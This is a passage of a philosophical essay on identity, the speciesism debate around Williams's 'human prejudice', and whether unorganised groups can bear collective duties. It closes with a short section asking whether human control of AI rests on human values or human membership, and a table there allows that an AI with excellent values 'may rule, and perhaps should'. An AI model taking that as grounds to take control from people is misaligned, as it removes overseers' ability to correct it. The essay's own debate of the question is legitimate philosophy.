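Scanlon (2018), in *Ideas of Identity and their Normative Status*, is wary of appeals to identity. A man who takes the largest slice of pizza and explains that he is greedy may be telling the truth, but he hasn't justified taking it. Jean-Paul Sartre called this kind of evasion bad faith. Scanlon worries that someone who chooses a career by trying to find out "who she is" may likewise be evading the question of what is worth doing, which she also has to decide.

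Korsgaard avoids this charge because people adopt their practical identities, or choose to keep them, and so are responsible for them. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that a Mafioso may value himself as a Mafioso, and it doesn't follow that he should murder people when the boss tells him to. Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso does have an obligation of a sort, but that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he had to value humanity, in himself and in others, and would give up the role.

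Scanlon's simpler answer is that identities like being a doctor or a brother do give people reasons, but only because there are prior reasons for having those identities. A doctor has reason to keep up with the side effects of drugs if she had good enough reason to become a doctor and has good enough reason to remain one. A brother has reason to visit his sick sister, partly because she expects it. But expectations create obligations only within relationships that people have reason to stay in, so someone in a demeaning relationship has no such obligation.

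Scanlon treats cultural groups similarly. Someone might keep up a group's customs because the tradition is worth preserving, because other members are relying on it, or because they enjoy taking part. Football fans who enjoy celebrating an old victory have a good reason to do so, but people who don't enjoy such things don't share that reason. A person may also feel at home with a group's manners, and Scanlon imagines discovering that he was "really Korean" in this sense. Karl could have all of these reasons for spending his Sunday on the sea wall, while the owner of the summer house may be concerned only for his own cellar.

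Membership seems to matter more in groups that people neither chose nor value, but Scanlon derives the obligation to join in such a group's efforts from a general rule about sharing burdens. An ascriptive identity is one that other people assign, as racists do when they treat skin colour as a reason to deny someone a job or a vote. A woman might attach no importance to her skin colour and still live among people who hold it against her. Their attitudes give her and others they target a shared reason to stand up for themselves, even if they were not a meaningful group before. If others are already organising, she also has an obligation not to leave the work to them. The same rule obliges people who live on low ground to help keep the river out, though it would sound odd to call living there an identity.

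Anthony Appiah, whose book *The Ethics of Identity* is Scanlon's starting point, gives identity a larger role. Appiah holds that people neither simply discover nor simply choose their identities, and that identities come with norms, which people express by saying "Because I am an L, I should do X." Many of these are norms of solidarity. Appiah writes that "the mere fact that somebody else is an X" may incline me to help them if I think of myself as one too.

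Scanlon tests this by imagining that a cancelled flight has stranded him at an airport abroad and that he can offer one other passenger a place in his car. He is about to offer it to the stranger he was chatting with on the plane, with whom he has nothing in common, when he notices somebody who shares some trait X with him. He asks whether he should reproach himself for overlooking that person. If X is "black", prejudice may mean that nobody else will help, but that would be a reason for any passenger to step in. If X is "woman", the other passenger might be safer and more comfortable riding with another woman. If X is "American", he sees no reason to favor the other American, who may be the only passenger who can't speak the local language, but then anybody who speaks it has a reason to help. Scanlon admits that he is unsure about these cases and has no argument against the view that a shared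 identity always provides some reason for solidarity.

Scanlon's airport example is a fair test of whether bare membership gives people a reason, but it may not be a fair test of belonging. To isolate the fact that two people are both American, Scanlon has to remove everything they might have done together. Removing the shared past from a friendship would also leave little to give anyone a reason, yet nobody would conclude that friendship gives no reasons. Still, most people included in a nation's "we" are strangers to each other, so the test suits nations better than it suits a fishing town.

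Scanlon's remarks on his own country separate values from membership most clearly. A newspaper article about who counts as "really" American made him want to reply that it was un-American to think race or religion had anything to do with it. He then noticed that his reply also relied on an idea of American identity, as a commitment to ideals such as the rule of law, tolerance and equal rights. But people anywhere have reason to value these ideals, and being American isn't why he is committed to them. Being American entitles him to pursue them in American politics, and living there gives him a special concern with what happens. Fellow citizens who reject the ideals keep all their rights, and he still has all his obligations to them. He feels estranged from them and is tempted to say that they aren't fully American, as the neighbour says that Tom is "not really one of us", but he thinks he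 should resist doing so.

### Importance to us and importance to the universe

Bernard Williams argued that membership in one group, the human species, is a reason in itself. He made the case in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death.

Williams first considered the old assumption that human beings have a definite amount of importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers who celebrated the dignity of man thought humanity was very important. Luther thought people were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell, who dwelt on how small the earth is in a vast and pitiless universe, thought humanity had almost no importance. Williams thought Russell had made the same mistake as the others, because the universe has no point of view from which people could be important or unimportant.

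Human beings have a point of view, and from it human beings are important. Williams argued that someone who puts people before other animals need only think that human beings matter more to us. He was replying to the objection, which critics sometimes make, that such a person must believe that human beings matter more absolutely.

This "us" refers to human beings both as the ones doing the valuing and as among the things valued. Williams found it unsurprising that the two go together, but Grau (2016) acknowledges in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, a defence of Williams's essay, that the first does not guarantee the second. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, is human, but his values give no special place to human beings. The absence of a cosmic point of view therefore leaves people free to care specially about their own species without giving them a reason to.

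### Why "it's a human being" can work as a reason

According to *Science and Speciesism*, Richard Ryder coined the term "speciesism" in the 1970s and Singer popularised it, defining it as a prejudice in favour of members of one's own species and against members of others. The comparison with racism and sexism is deliberate, and it implies that being human should no more be a reason to save someone's life than being white is a reason to give a man a job.

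Williams answered that mentioning someone's race and saying "it's a human being" function differently. Few racists have thought that a bare mention of race was a reason. Some discriminated silently, since everyone around them did the same. When they had to justify themselves, they made claims about intelligence or character, which at least looked relevant but were false and served to keep the system going. People who say "it's a human being" are open about their preference, since they speak of human rights, and they usually give no further reason for it. If they hear that human beings are in a burning building, they send all the help they can without asking what the people inside are like.

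It is also hard to see what could justify favoring humans for being human. Humans have language, literature and technology, but Williams couldn't see what these had to do with eating other animals and not people. One could say it is simply better that culture should flourish, but that assumes a ranking of value independent of anyone's point of view. Even on such a ranking, humans might not come first. Williams thought the diversity of insects was as spectacular as anything in evolution, yet people kill them with insecticide.

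Williams conceded that none of this proves that preferring human beings isn't a prejudice. A critic can say that a prejudice must run very deep if people can't even invent an excuse for it. But he argued that the critics are in no better position. Singer replaces species with the features that make someone a person, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, and asks whether each individual has them. Williams asked why those features should count and being human should not. If they count because people care about them, people care about human beings too. If they count because a world with such features is better, the argument again relies on a standard of value independent of what anyone cares about.

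Singer is a utilitarian, so his real answer is that suffering matters, whoever suffers. Utilitarians often explain this with an ideal observer, who knows about all the suffering in the world and weighs it all equally. Williams asked them to imagine taking on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds. He thought it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could.

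Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both objected that this observer counts only suffering, and that one who also counted happiness would want to destroy the planet only if life were on balance not worth living. Grau replies that no sane and decent person could bear that much suffering, whatever joy came with it. He compares this to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau may be right about what a person could bear, but utilitarians don't need anyone to become the observer, just as a judge can sentence fairly without feeling what every victim felt. Singer and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument, although Williams's question about why suffering should outrank everything else people care about doesn't depend on who is right here.

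### The visitors who would run things better

Human beings have so far had only each other to justify themselves to, and Williams thought this made favouring humans different from racism. A white man who thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. With other animals, that is the only possible question, because no animal can argue its own case. Williams used science fiction to consider what would happen if a non-human could.

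Harman's beings from space didn't care about human life at all, and Williams agreed that hostile invaders pose no great ethical puzzle. His own visitors are harder cases. The first kind are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, their faces seething with what look like worms, and they want to live closely with us. The second kind are passably good-looking, kind and reasonable. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans have, and have learned that a species causes instability if it asserts itself too much or keeps too much cultural independence. So they propose to take charge and painlessly remove human prejudices and, as far as necessary, some other human peculiarities.

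Williams expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a larger group that wants to absorb it, which is how Basque separatists see themselves. The ethical concept in both cases, he argued, is loyalty to one's group, or identity with it, rather than "Basque" or "human being". In the imagined case the group is the species. His central claim was that people already use this concept whenever they give someone special consideration for being human. They have never needed to spell it out because no other creature they know can appeal to its own species in return.

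The collaborators are as human as the resisters, whatever they believe. But they need arguments that the visitors can also accept, so they rely on moral principles that both species share. They therefore agree with the visitors about what is right but belong to a different group, much as Aino agrees with Ruth about the herring but lives across the bay.

Williams denied that shared principles must settle the matter in the collaborators' favour. Principles that any rational being could accept wouldn't necessarily determine whether or how two very different species should share a life. The two species might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. Similarly, the town and Aino's village both believe in keeping promises and leaving enough fish to breed, but neither belief settles whether they should merge their councils.

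Suppose, though, that the two species are going to live together, and that the visitors know from long experience that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice. Williams granted that the shared principles then favour the visitors and that the collaborators must be right. But the visitors might also conclude, fairly and with great foresight, that human prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams said that a believer in purely universal principles might have to agree, and that if she hesitated, she could not be sure that her reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He thought that "Which side are you on?" would then be the only question left to ask.

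### Answers to Williams's question

In a reply published in 2009, which Grau quotes, Singer said that the right and courageous response was to set aside tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." If a fair and well-informed judge found that only removing humanity could prevent much greater misery, Singer would accept the verdict, though he thought it far-fetched that a judge ever would find this.

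Savulescu argued that morality might require people to give up their lives, but that self-interest is an independent source of reasons and could justify them in resisting. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams had asked whether someone who believes in universal principles could defend resistance on moral grounds. Self-interest also gives too few people a reason to resist. A woman with a month to live and no children would gain nothing by resisting, so if she joined the resisters, it would have to be for some other reason.

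Many people think it wrong to reshape anybody's mind or culture without their consent, however good the results. Neither Savulescu nor Williams makes much of this moral reason, but people could use it to resist the visitors on a principle that applies to every species. A resister can test whether this is what moves her by imagining that humans are the wise administrators and the visitors are the quarrelsome natives. If she would still object, she is defending self-government, and loyalty to her species has little to do with it. If she would object only when humans are the ones being managed, Williams has described her correctly. He allows for the objection about consent only by stipulating that the visitors have found that toleration leads to injustice, and that under their principles this finding outweighs anybody's consent.

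Scanlon's account of threatened groups suggests another reason: people who face a common danger have reason to band together, whatever they think of each other. Humans about to lose control of their own affairs would be such a group. Williams noticed that critically minded people tend to approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and disapprove of it in dominant ones, but he left open why. If Scanlon is right, this may be because subordinate groups are under threat and dominant groups usually are not. Humans would then have a good reason to stand together against the visitors, but that reason would not justify how they treat chickens.

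### The parallel with racism and the charge of arbitrariness

Savulescu also attacked the idea that "it's a human being" works differently as a reason from "he's white". He said the difference is accidental, because racists could have appealed to race alone, without theories about intelligence, and humans could have offered bad theories about souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked and never said that they had to work that way, and that a fact about people can be deep even if it could have been otherwise.

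This is a fair reading of Williams, but it concedes a lot. If a society's racists were open and felt no need for excuses, their racism would be no more acceptable than the usual kind, so a lack of excuses can't be what makes the preference for humans acceptable. At most, the difference shows that nobody can refute the preference as people refuted racist theories, by showing that their factual claims were wrong.

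Savulescu also objected throughout his chapter that species is arbitrary. Belonging to one means being able to interbreed with certain creatures, or having certain chromosomes, and neither seems to matter morally. He imagined discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He argued that hardly anyone would mind, so species can't be what people care about.

Grau draws the opposite conclusion from the same case. He thinks people would go on regarding their silicon neighbours as human beings, which suggests that "human being" was never a biological term. He follows Raimond Gaita and Cora Diamond, who think the everyday idea of a human being grows out of how people live with one another. Diamond's best-known example, in *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), is that we don't eat our dead. People bury a man killed by lightning, even though he can no longer think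 or suffer and his flesh might be good to eat. Diamond thought it was a mistake to look for some property of the corpse that would justify this. In her view, children learn what a human being is partly by sitting at a table where people eat animals. She did not mean to excuse eating animals, and thought people generally failed to appreciate animals' moral standing.

Jeff McMahan, who thinks people should judge each creature by its own characteristics, agrees that his view makes these habits hard to justify. He asks whether that is a reason to doubt the view or the habits. Savulescu appeals to habits himself, saying that when doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, they show that personhood is what they value. Grau answers that removing a tube is far from clear proof that nobody values the patient's life.

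Diamond's reply to the charge of arbitrariness is persuasive, but if the relevant idea of a human being comes from people's responses to each other, then the test of membership depends on whom people already count as "one of us". Past societies have responded to slaves and foreigners as less than fully human. A defender of Diamond can say that these societies were wrong about who is human, but probably needs something like biology to support that claim.

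*Slandering Speciesism*, a defence of speciesism, corrects a common misunderstanding. People have generally thought that being human is enough for full moral standing, but not that it is necessary. They have long imagined other creatures they would recognise as equals, such as the crowd in the cantina in *Star Wars*. So somebody who gives weight to being human can regard Williams's visitors as moral equals and still have to decide whose side to take.

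### One human, one extraterrestrial and a fire

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) tried to measure how much weight species membership should have. They changed Williams's burning building example so that the human beings inside were permanently unconscious. It seems much less obvious that people should do everything possible to save them, which suggests that the original example worked because readers assumed the building was full of persons.

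They then considered two more fires, each with time for only one rescue. In the first, the choice is between a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who can think, plan and feel as people do. They think one must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the choice is between two persons, only one of whom is human. They think it plausible that one may save the human, and they tentatively explain why. Common-sense morality allows people to favour those with whom they have a valuable relationship, for example by saving a drowning brother instead of two drowning strangers. All humans, and only humans, share the history in which the species developed its distinctive capacities, and this might be a relationship worth valuing. Any reason it gives to favour humans would be weak, and would count only after people had met their duties to all persons, human or not.

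The second fire doesn't quite show this. If both lives matter equally and only one rescue is possible, a rescuer may presumably save either, even without partiality. The brother on the pier is a better test because the rescuer may save him instead of two strangers. The equivalent test for a group is whether someone may save one human instead of two extraterrestrials, and people who were confident about the brother might hesitate. Pugh and colleagues also recognise that partiality towards a group needs some safeguard against racism. Sharing a race with one person wouldn't justify saving that person instead of two others. Shared history alone can't be the safeguard, since people also claim a shared history with others of their race or nation.

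Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, argues that Singer failed to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice, and that most people hold a different view anyway, which he calls modal personism. Roughly, it gives special weight to anyone who is a person or could have been one. This would explain, without reference to species, why people put a man with severe brain damage from birth before a mouse, since he could have been a person and the mouse could not. Kagan isn't confident that the view can be defended. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* reaches his conclusion about prejudice by another route, and says that many philosophers find his argument deeply unsatisfactory.

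### Where the two sides remain apart

The dispute is about where a justification can end. Williams and Diamond think that a concern as basic as the concern for other human beings can stand without support, since any support would be less certain than the concern itself. Singer and Savulescu think that people should distrust a preference for their own kind, however basic it feels. The dispute has little to do with factory farming, since Grau finds the case against it completely convincing and Williams thought that the opponents of speciesism quite often had a point about particular policies.

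Each side also finds absurd what the other accepts. Williams thought there was something crazy in the idea that people should prevent animals from hurting each other in the wild. McMahan has written that we have reason to desire the extinction of all carnivorous species, if we could bring it about with few drawbacks. Grau doubts that argument will ever lead the two sides to agree. He admits that this view itself belongs to one side, because the other would say that somebody has simply made a mistake. *Science and Speciesism* notes that defenders of speciesism are a minority among ethicists. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) is among the works that take Williams's side against Savulescu.

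People who accept loyalty to the species as a reason still have to say how strong it is. Williams showed that the idea is coherent and familiar, but he did not say how much injustice a loyal human being may tolerate for the sake of human peculiarities. His question about sides can't settle that, because a person can be on her family's side and still report her brother to the police.

### Groups smaller than humankind

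Richard Rorty doubted that "she's a human being" moves people as much as Williams supposed. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), he considered the Danes and Italians who hid Jewish neighbours during the Second World War. He thought they might sometimes have explained that Jews were fellow human beings, but would more often have said that the person they hid was a fellow Jutlander, a fellow Milanese, or another parent of small children. In his view, solidarity is strongest when "us" means something smaller and more local than the human race. He similarly advised American liberals concerned about the misery of young black people in the cities to call them fellow Americans rather than fellow human beings, because he thought this would persuade more of their fellow citizens.

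Rorty took the idea of morality as a matter of "we" from Sellars, but he hoped that people would keep extending "we" to those they had thought of as "them". He expected novels and journalism, which describe pain and humiliation in detail, to do more for this than theories about human nature. He thought that people could learn to notice similarities between themselves and others, but that there was no shared human essence to recognise.

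Norman Geras challenged Rorty's historical claim in *Solidarity in the Conversation of Humankind* (1995). He reviewed rescuers' own accounts and found that many gave the reason Rorty considered weak, that the people at the door were human beings in danger. This is better evidence than Rorty offered, since he had mostly guessed at what rescuers would say. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, as Cohen's students were when they followed their party and credited their own philosophy of government. A rescuer might sincerely say she acted out of common humanity even if she opened the door because she knew the person from the market.

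Williams and Rorty could both be right about different cases. Sending a fire engine to strangers costs each taxpayer very little, and "there are people inside" is enough. Hiding a family for two years could get the rescuer killed, and there a closer tie may make the difference. But Rorty's claim is about what moves people, and a description can move people more without being a better reason. If Aino's village caught fire, Ruth might fill more boats by telling the town "They land their fish here" than by saying that there were human beings across the bay. Yet the villagers would need help just as badly if they had always landed their fish somewhere else.

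## Whether an unorganised "we" can have a duty

If Aino's village did catch fire, the people watching from the town's harbour wall might all want to help and think of the villagers as neighbours, and still do nothing useful. Somebody would say, "We must do something." But no single watcher could put out the fire, and the watchers have no way of deciding anything as a group, so it isn't obvious who has the duty to act.

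### Groups that can decide

The town council is in a different position. In *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) hold that a group is an agent if it has its own decision procedure, distinct from how any one member decides alone. The procedure uses a rule, such as majority vote, to reach a decision from what the members believe and want or what the group has already decided. If the group decides to act, the procedure also gives members roles that are together sufficient to carry out the decision. Members can also introduce moral reasons into the procedure. Collins and Lawford-Smith conclude that states, firms and churches can have the same kinds of duty as a person, including duties to keep promises and to make up for past harm.

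Organisation is separate from membership and group identity. The people who buy herring in a country are an unorganised group, but nearly all of them are also citizens of a state, which is organised. A duty might therefore fall on the state and not on "consumers", even if the two groups have almost the same members.

### Lawford-Smith's argument

In *What "We"?* (2015), Holly Lawford-Smith argued that people without any such procedure can't have a duty together. She criticised the writer George Monbiot, who had said in a lecture on saving nature that only mobilisation works and that "we" cannot be bothered to do it. She also criticised philosophers such as Peter Singer and Garrett Cullity, who hold that the affluent as a group ought to relieve poverty.

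She grants that "we ought" is sometimes shorthand for "each of us ought". This works if success depends on every person, as when a supermarket will stop providing plastic bags only if no customer complains. It also works if each contribution does some good by itself, as donations for malaria nets do. Her argument concerns the remaining cases, in which what one person should do depends on the others. For example, you and two friends come across a broken-down car that takes three people to push, but your friends dislike the driver and sit down by the road. You have no duty to push alone, because the car won't move, and at most you ought to push if they will.

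For these cases, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody, whether a person or a group, has a duty to do what they cannot do.
2. "Can" means having the ability and the opportunity, so that one would probably succeed if one tried.
3. Only an agent can try.
4. A group is an agent only if it has common goals and a way of assigning roles, and at least two people intend to take these into account in their own decisions.
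5. Humanity, the affluent and the global community don't meet this condition.
6. So none of them has a duty to stop climate change or end poverty.

Step 2 excludes outcomes that a group produces by chance. Lawford-Smith imagines a cattle farm that will close if fewer than 60 per cent of its regular customers order this month. By chance, enough of them fall ill, travel or get their meat elsewhere, and the farm closes. The customers together caused the closure, but that doesn't show that they could have had a duty to close the farm.

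Lawford-Smith gives the example of a hundred people who litter a small lake, one each day, until the fish die. If they are together responsible for killing the fish, they must have had a shared duty not to. She argues that they are not responsible as a group, because no group existed that could have had that duty. Each person is to blame for littering, and she accepts that a hundred small amounts of blame may not add up to the loss of the fish.

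Climate change fits her argument well, because most people's emissions make no difference on their own, and a solution would require people to take on roles they couldn't work out individually. Poverty fits less well. More donors often do more good, but after some disasters bad logistics or corrupt governments keep supplies from getting through, and further donations don't help.

She proposes two alternatives to talk of what "we" owe. One is for people to become more responsive to each other. For example, a student who sees others painting protest signs starts fixing the signs to poles without waiting for instructions. This is enough when everyone wants the same thing and can see what to do. For harder problems, she adopts Stephanie Collins's idea that individuals have duties to collectivise, which means taking steps to form a group that can act. They can signal that they will help if others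 do, take the lead once others have signalled, and persuade people who hold back. Once the group exists, it can have the duty and divide the work among its members.

Lawford-Smith considers the objection that signalling is as futile as pushing the car if nobody will respond. She replies that a person can at least signal alone, and that a nod may be enough. She concedes that willing people may still fail to agree on a plan or a leader.

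She concedes that when a person is beaten to death in front of twenty witnesses, any few of whom could have stopped it together, we can lament the suffering but can't call it "avoidable", because no agent controlled the outcome. This is hard to accept, since several witnesses could have prevented the death by each doing something they were able to do, which is what people ordinarily mean by "avoidable".

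### Held's train passengers

The example of the witnesses is based on a case in Virginia Held's 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* One of seven strangers in a subway car attacks the smallest of them and, over about five minutes, beats and strangles him to death. None of the other five could stop the attacker alone, but two or more almost certainly could, without serious injury. Held thought the five could be responsible together for doing nothing, since any reasonable person would want the attack to stop and could see how to stop it.

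Lawford-Smith has two replies. The first is that the five might count as organised after all, because social norms and common knowledge do what a leader or a vote would do elsewhere. The second, which she prefers, is that each of the five has a duty to respond to the others, and there is no further duty. The first reply concedes a lot, because if shared norms can organise strangers who have never spoken, many of the groups she wanted to exclude might qualify too. Schmid later accepts something close to this for the same kind of case, and holds that what matters is practical knowledge of what the strangers should be doing together, rather than organisation.

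### Two rescuers and three children

Blomberg and Petersson's *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* defends shared duties with a case structured like Tom and Aino's two fishing banks. Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides. One child is trapped in one room and two in another. Agnetha can break in, but a rescue works only if Benny brings his fire extinguisher to the same room. They cannot talk and have time for only one room, so no child survives if they choose different rooms.

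It seems right to tell them, "You must save the two children!" Neither could obey this alone, so it is addressed to both of them together. If each could ask only "What should I do?", they would be stuck guessing, as Tom and Aino were. Blomberg and Petersson think that people limited to that question could have duties to respond to each other but no duty together. Ordinary people can also ask "What should we do?" and reason as a team. On their account, several people have a duty to do something together if and only if:

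- it would bring about the morally best outcome available;
- they are able to do it together in the circumstances;
- each has the capacity, in that situation, to see things from the group's point of view and to work out what the group should do.

The capacity for team reasoning thus replaces the decision procedure. It is sufficient only together with the other two conditions, but Agnetha and Benny can have the duty without using it. Blomberg and Petersson answer Lawford-Smith's step 3 by saying that two people can try to do something together, because each can try to do their part.

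Blomberg and Petersson also think the duty survives if neither rescuer will cooperate. Suppose each knows that the other is a racist who would refuse to save the two children because of their skin colour. Benny has no duty to run to the second room, where he could do nothing alone. But he and Agnetha still have a duty together to save the children, and they are jointly to blame if the children die. Collins and Frank Hindriks object that if Agnetha refuses, Benny is unable to do his part, so the pair is unable to act. Blomberg and Petersson reply that her refusal removes his opportunity but not his ability. A pianist and a flautist are still able to play a duet when both are sulking. This seems the better view, since otherwise two people could cancel a shared duty by both refusing to fulfil it.

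The capacity condition is less secure. Whether it holds is supposed to depend on the situation, and Blomberg and Petersson admit that they can't say exactly when it does, though a shared space and a chance to communicate help. Suppose Agnetha and Benny come from feuding families and neither can think of the other as a partner. If this means that they lack the capacity, they have no duty because they are hostile to each other. If they are only unwilling, almost everyone has the capacity in almost every situation, and the condition excludes very little.

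### Schwenkenbecher's stronger condition

In *Collective Moral Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher (2019) argues that people have a duty together when each of them has good enough reason to think as "we". The mere capacity to act together is not enough. Each must have reason to consider the joint option, to believe that it is morally best, and to work out their own part from it. They must also be able to carry it out together, without undue burdens or overriding duties. These reasons depend on the evidence that a conscientious person would have.

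In one of her examples, two people are in separate rooms, each with a red button. Each hears that a trapped person will go free only if both press. Neither knows what the other will do, but most people would presumably think that both ought to press. In another example, it takes two hikers to lift a tree off a third. If one of the two hasn't noticed the accident, they may not yet have a duty together, but the other can create one by shouting for help.

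This condition and the weaker one give different results when people know that the others will refuse. According to Blomberg and Petersson, Schwenkenbecher would have to say that the two racists have no shared duty, since neither has any reason to plan a rescue that the other will wreck, and they think this is a mistake. It does seem odd that strong evidence of the pair's bad character would free them from a duty. However, her condition explains why it matters to tell people things, while the weaker one relies on a capacity that people already have whether or not anyone shouts.

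Schwenkenbecher also considers helpers who can't agree on what to do. Held thought that the group would still be responsible for the failure but its members would not. She thinks this depends on the evidence and on how complicated the task is. A random crowd may be unable to do the task, in which case it has no duty to do it, though its members may have a duty to organise.

### Humanity as the bearer of a duty

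When "we" means all of humanity, there is nobody outside the group to organise it. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe accepts that humanity isn't an agent but argues that it can still have duties. He is interested in this partly because of human rights. If people have a right to enough food, somebody must have the duty to see that they get it, and if no one else does, humanity as a whole could have that duty.

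Wringe considers two reasons to believe that only agents have duties. One is the principle that "ought" implies "can". He replies that this requires at most a potential agent, and that nobody has shown that the world's people could never organise themselves. A critic might object that organising is itself an action, so humanity would already have to be an agent. But by that reasoning no group agent could ever form, and companies do form, through the actions of their individual founders. Wringe (2020), in *Global obligations, collective capacities, and 'ought implies can'*, adds that the usual version of the principle isn't suited to things that people do only together.

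The other reason is that a claim about duty needs an addressee, someone whose conduct could change if they accepted it. Wringe agrees, but thinks the addressee can differ from the bearer of the duty. For example, the claim that young children ought to be quiet at the theatre is addressed to their parents, whose job is to quieten them. Similarly, one might hold that the German people in 1945 had a duty to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice under the laws of the time. No individual could do that without a working legal system, but each could help to set up a state with proper courts, and on Wringe's account the shared duty gave each of them a duty to do so.

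Lawford-Smith notes that she and Wringe recommend much the same thing. She thinks individuals should organise because of the good an organisation could do, while he thinks they should because humanity already has a duty. If no one acts, both accounts imply that billions of people have failed to signal, persuade and organise, but his also implies that humanity has failed to feed the hungry, which is closer to what a hungry person would complain about.

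### From two strangers to everyone alive

The views diverge as the group grows. In each of four cases, the danger comes from the sea. In the first, a boat has rolled onto a woman on the beach below Aino's village, the tide is rising, and it takes two strangers to lift the boat. In the second, a current is carrying off a swimmer, and fifteen of the forty people on the beach would have to form a chain to reach him. In the third, the village floods as the sea level rises, partly because of what a country's consumers buy and burn. In the fourth, the group is everyone alive.

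| | Two strangers | Beach crowd | A country's consumers | All living people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawford-Smith | No shared duty, but each should signal and respond | The same, unless norms have already organised them | None as consumers; individuals should organise | None; individuals should organise |
| Held | Yes | Yes, if it is clear what to do | Doubtful, since it is not clear | Doubtful, for the same reason |
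| Blomberg and Petersson | Yes | Yes, if the scene lets people think as a group | Doubtful | More doubtful |
| Schwenkenbecher | Yes, if each has reason to think as "we" | Yes, on the same condition | In a weak sense, if a plan is public | In a weak sense, if a plan is public |
| Wringe | Yes | Yes | Yes, addressed to individuals | Yes, addressed to individuals |

Some of these entries extend a view beyond the cases its author discussed. In the case of two strangers, everyone agrees that each should do something, and the dispute is about how to describe it.

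The crowd adds a problem, because it contains more people than the rescue needs. Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together* gives a similar example from a station in Perth, Western Australia, where a man became trapped between a train and the platform in 2014. Dozens of commuters tilted the train to free him. Any one of them could have reasoned that the others would manage without help, or that one more person wouldn't be enough.

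The strength of that reasoning depends on how likely the others are to join. On the beach, one person's joining decides the outcome only if exactly 14 of the other 39 join. If each of them is as likely as not to join, independently of the rest, the chance of this is about 2.7 per cent. A 2.7 per cent chance of saving a life outweighs the inconvenience of getting wet, so someone who asks only "What should I do?" still has a good reason to go in. But if each of the others has only a one-in-ten chance of joining, the chance drops to about one in 90,000. Asking "What should we do?" makes the most difference in a crowd like this, where people expect little of each other and might all stay on the sand although they could easily have saved the swimmer.

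Consumers can't see each other or agree on a plan, so Schwenkenbecher, in *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, objects to arguing from small rescues to global duties, as she thinks Cullity and Wringe do. Wringe's example is two people in a building with a damaged roof. One can type an email to the owner, but only the other can describe the damage. They can talk, the job is quick, and they have nothing more urgent to do, none of which is true of the world's population.

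She distinguishes cooperative action, in which people have to adjust to each other as they do in a tango, from distributive action, in which separate contributions add up towards a common goal. Large unorganised groups can often manage the second kind. It is often enough for the people involved to know of a common plan, which charities and public campaigns can supply, and to think it likely that some others are following it too. But reforming trade agreements takes cooperation, ideally between institutions, and separate donations do not amount to that, however many people give. She says the resulting duties of ordinary people are collective only in a weak sense. Even this is a change from 2013, when she opposed the idea of large-scale collective duties.

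Her criticism is a good reason to doubt that humanity has one large duty to hold back the sea. It doesn't refute Wringe, who can agree that most people should begin by organising. Wringe also counts the flooded villagers as part of humanity, and it would be strange to tell them that they are failing in this duty along with everybody else. He could answer that people owe different contributions to a shared duty, but he would then need to explain how to divide them.

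### What to do on hearing "we must act"

Suppose the council has issued no order and Ruth tells the ten skippers, "We must stop fishing." As before, the herring recover only if at least eight boats stay in port.

If seven others are already staying in, Tom's choice decides whether the herring recover, and all these views give him a strong reason to join. Belić and Božac, in *Structural Injustice, Shared Obligations, and Global Civil Society*, think that if an organisation is already working on the problem, people aren't entirely free to ignore it. In their view, civil society organisations give a vague shared duty a definite goal, so people have a duty to support them.

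If nobody has organised anything, Lawford-Smith thinks Tom should tell the others that he will stay in if seven of them do, and then try to persuade the doubters. Wringe thinks the skippers already have a duty together, so Tom should do much the same. Schwenkenbecher (2021), in *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents*, also holds that a shared duty gives each person a duty to establish and promote the joint effort, and adds that people may sometimes even use force to make others comply. Force goes well beyond a nod, so allowing it makes it more important to know whether the shared duty exists.

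The hardest case is when Tom has tried all this and the other nine boats go out anyway. Schwenkenbecher draws on Christopher Woodard's idea that a good pattern of action can give someone a reason to play their part even if no one else is willing. But that reason weakens as the others become less willing, and Tom's need to earn a living could outweigh it. Blomberg and Petersson would say that the skippers are failing in a shared duty, but that Tom has no individual duty to stay in port alone. Lawford-Smith would agree about Tom but deny the shared duty. So none of them clearly requires him to give up a season's income for nothing. Doing one's share regardless makes most sense in the cases she set aside at the start, such as giving malaria nets, where each net protects whoever sleeps under it even if nobody else gives.

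## Human values or human membership as the ground for human control of AI

"We humans should keep control of the future" is the same kind of claim as "we should close the harbour". People who say it usually mean that AI systems shouldn't end up running the world, even if they become far more capable than people. One possible ground for the claim is that humans have better values than AIs would, so the future will go better in human hands. The other is that humans are us, and people may prefer to be governed by their own kind.

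Both grounds tell people to resist a cruel AI, so it is easy to run them together. They come apart in two other cases:

| | If the ground is values | If the ground is membership |
|---|---|---|
| An AI with excellent values | It may rule, and perhaps should | It should not rule, however well it would do so |
| A human with terrible values | Nobody should trust this person with power | This person is still one of us and keeps a say |

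The AI is like Aino, who wanted what Ruth wanted but was not on the town's roll. The human is like Tom, though Tom was much nicer than this human.

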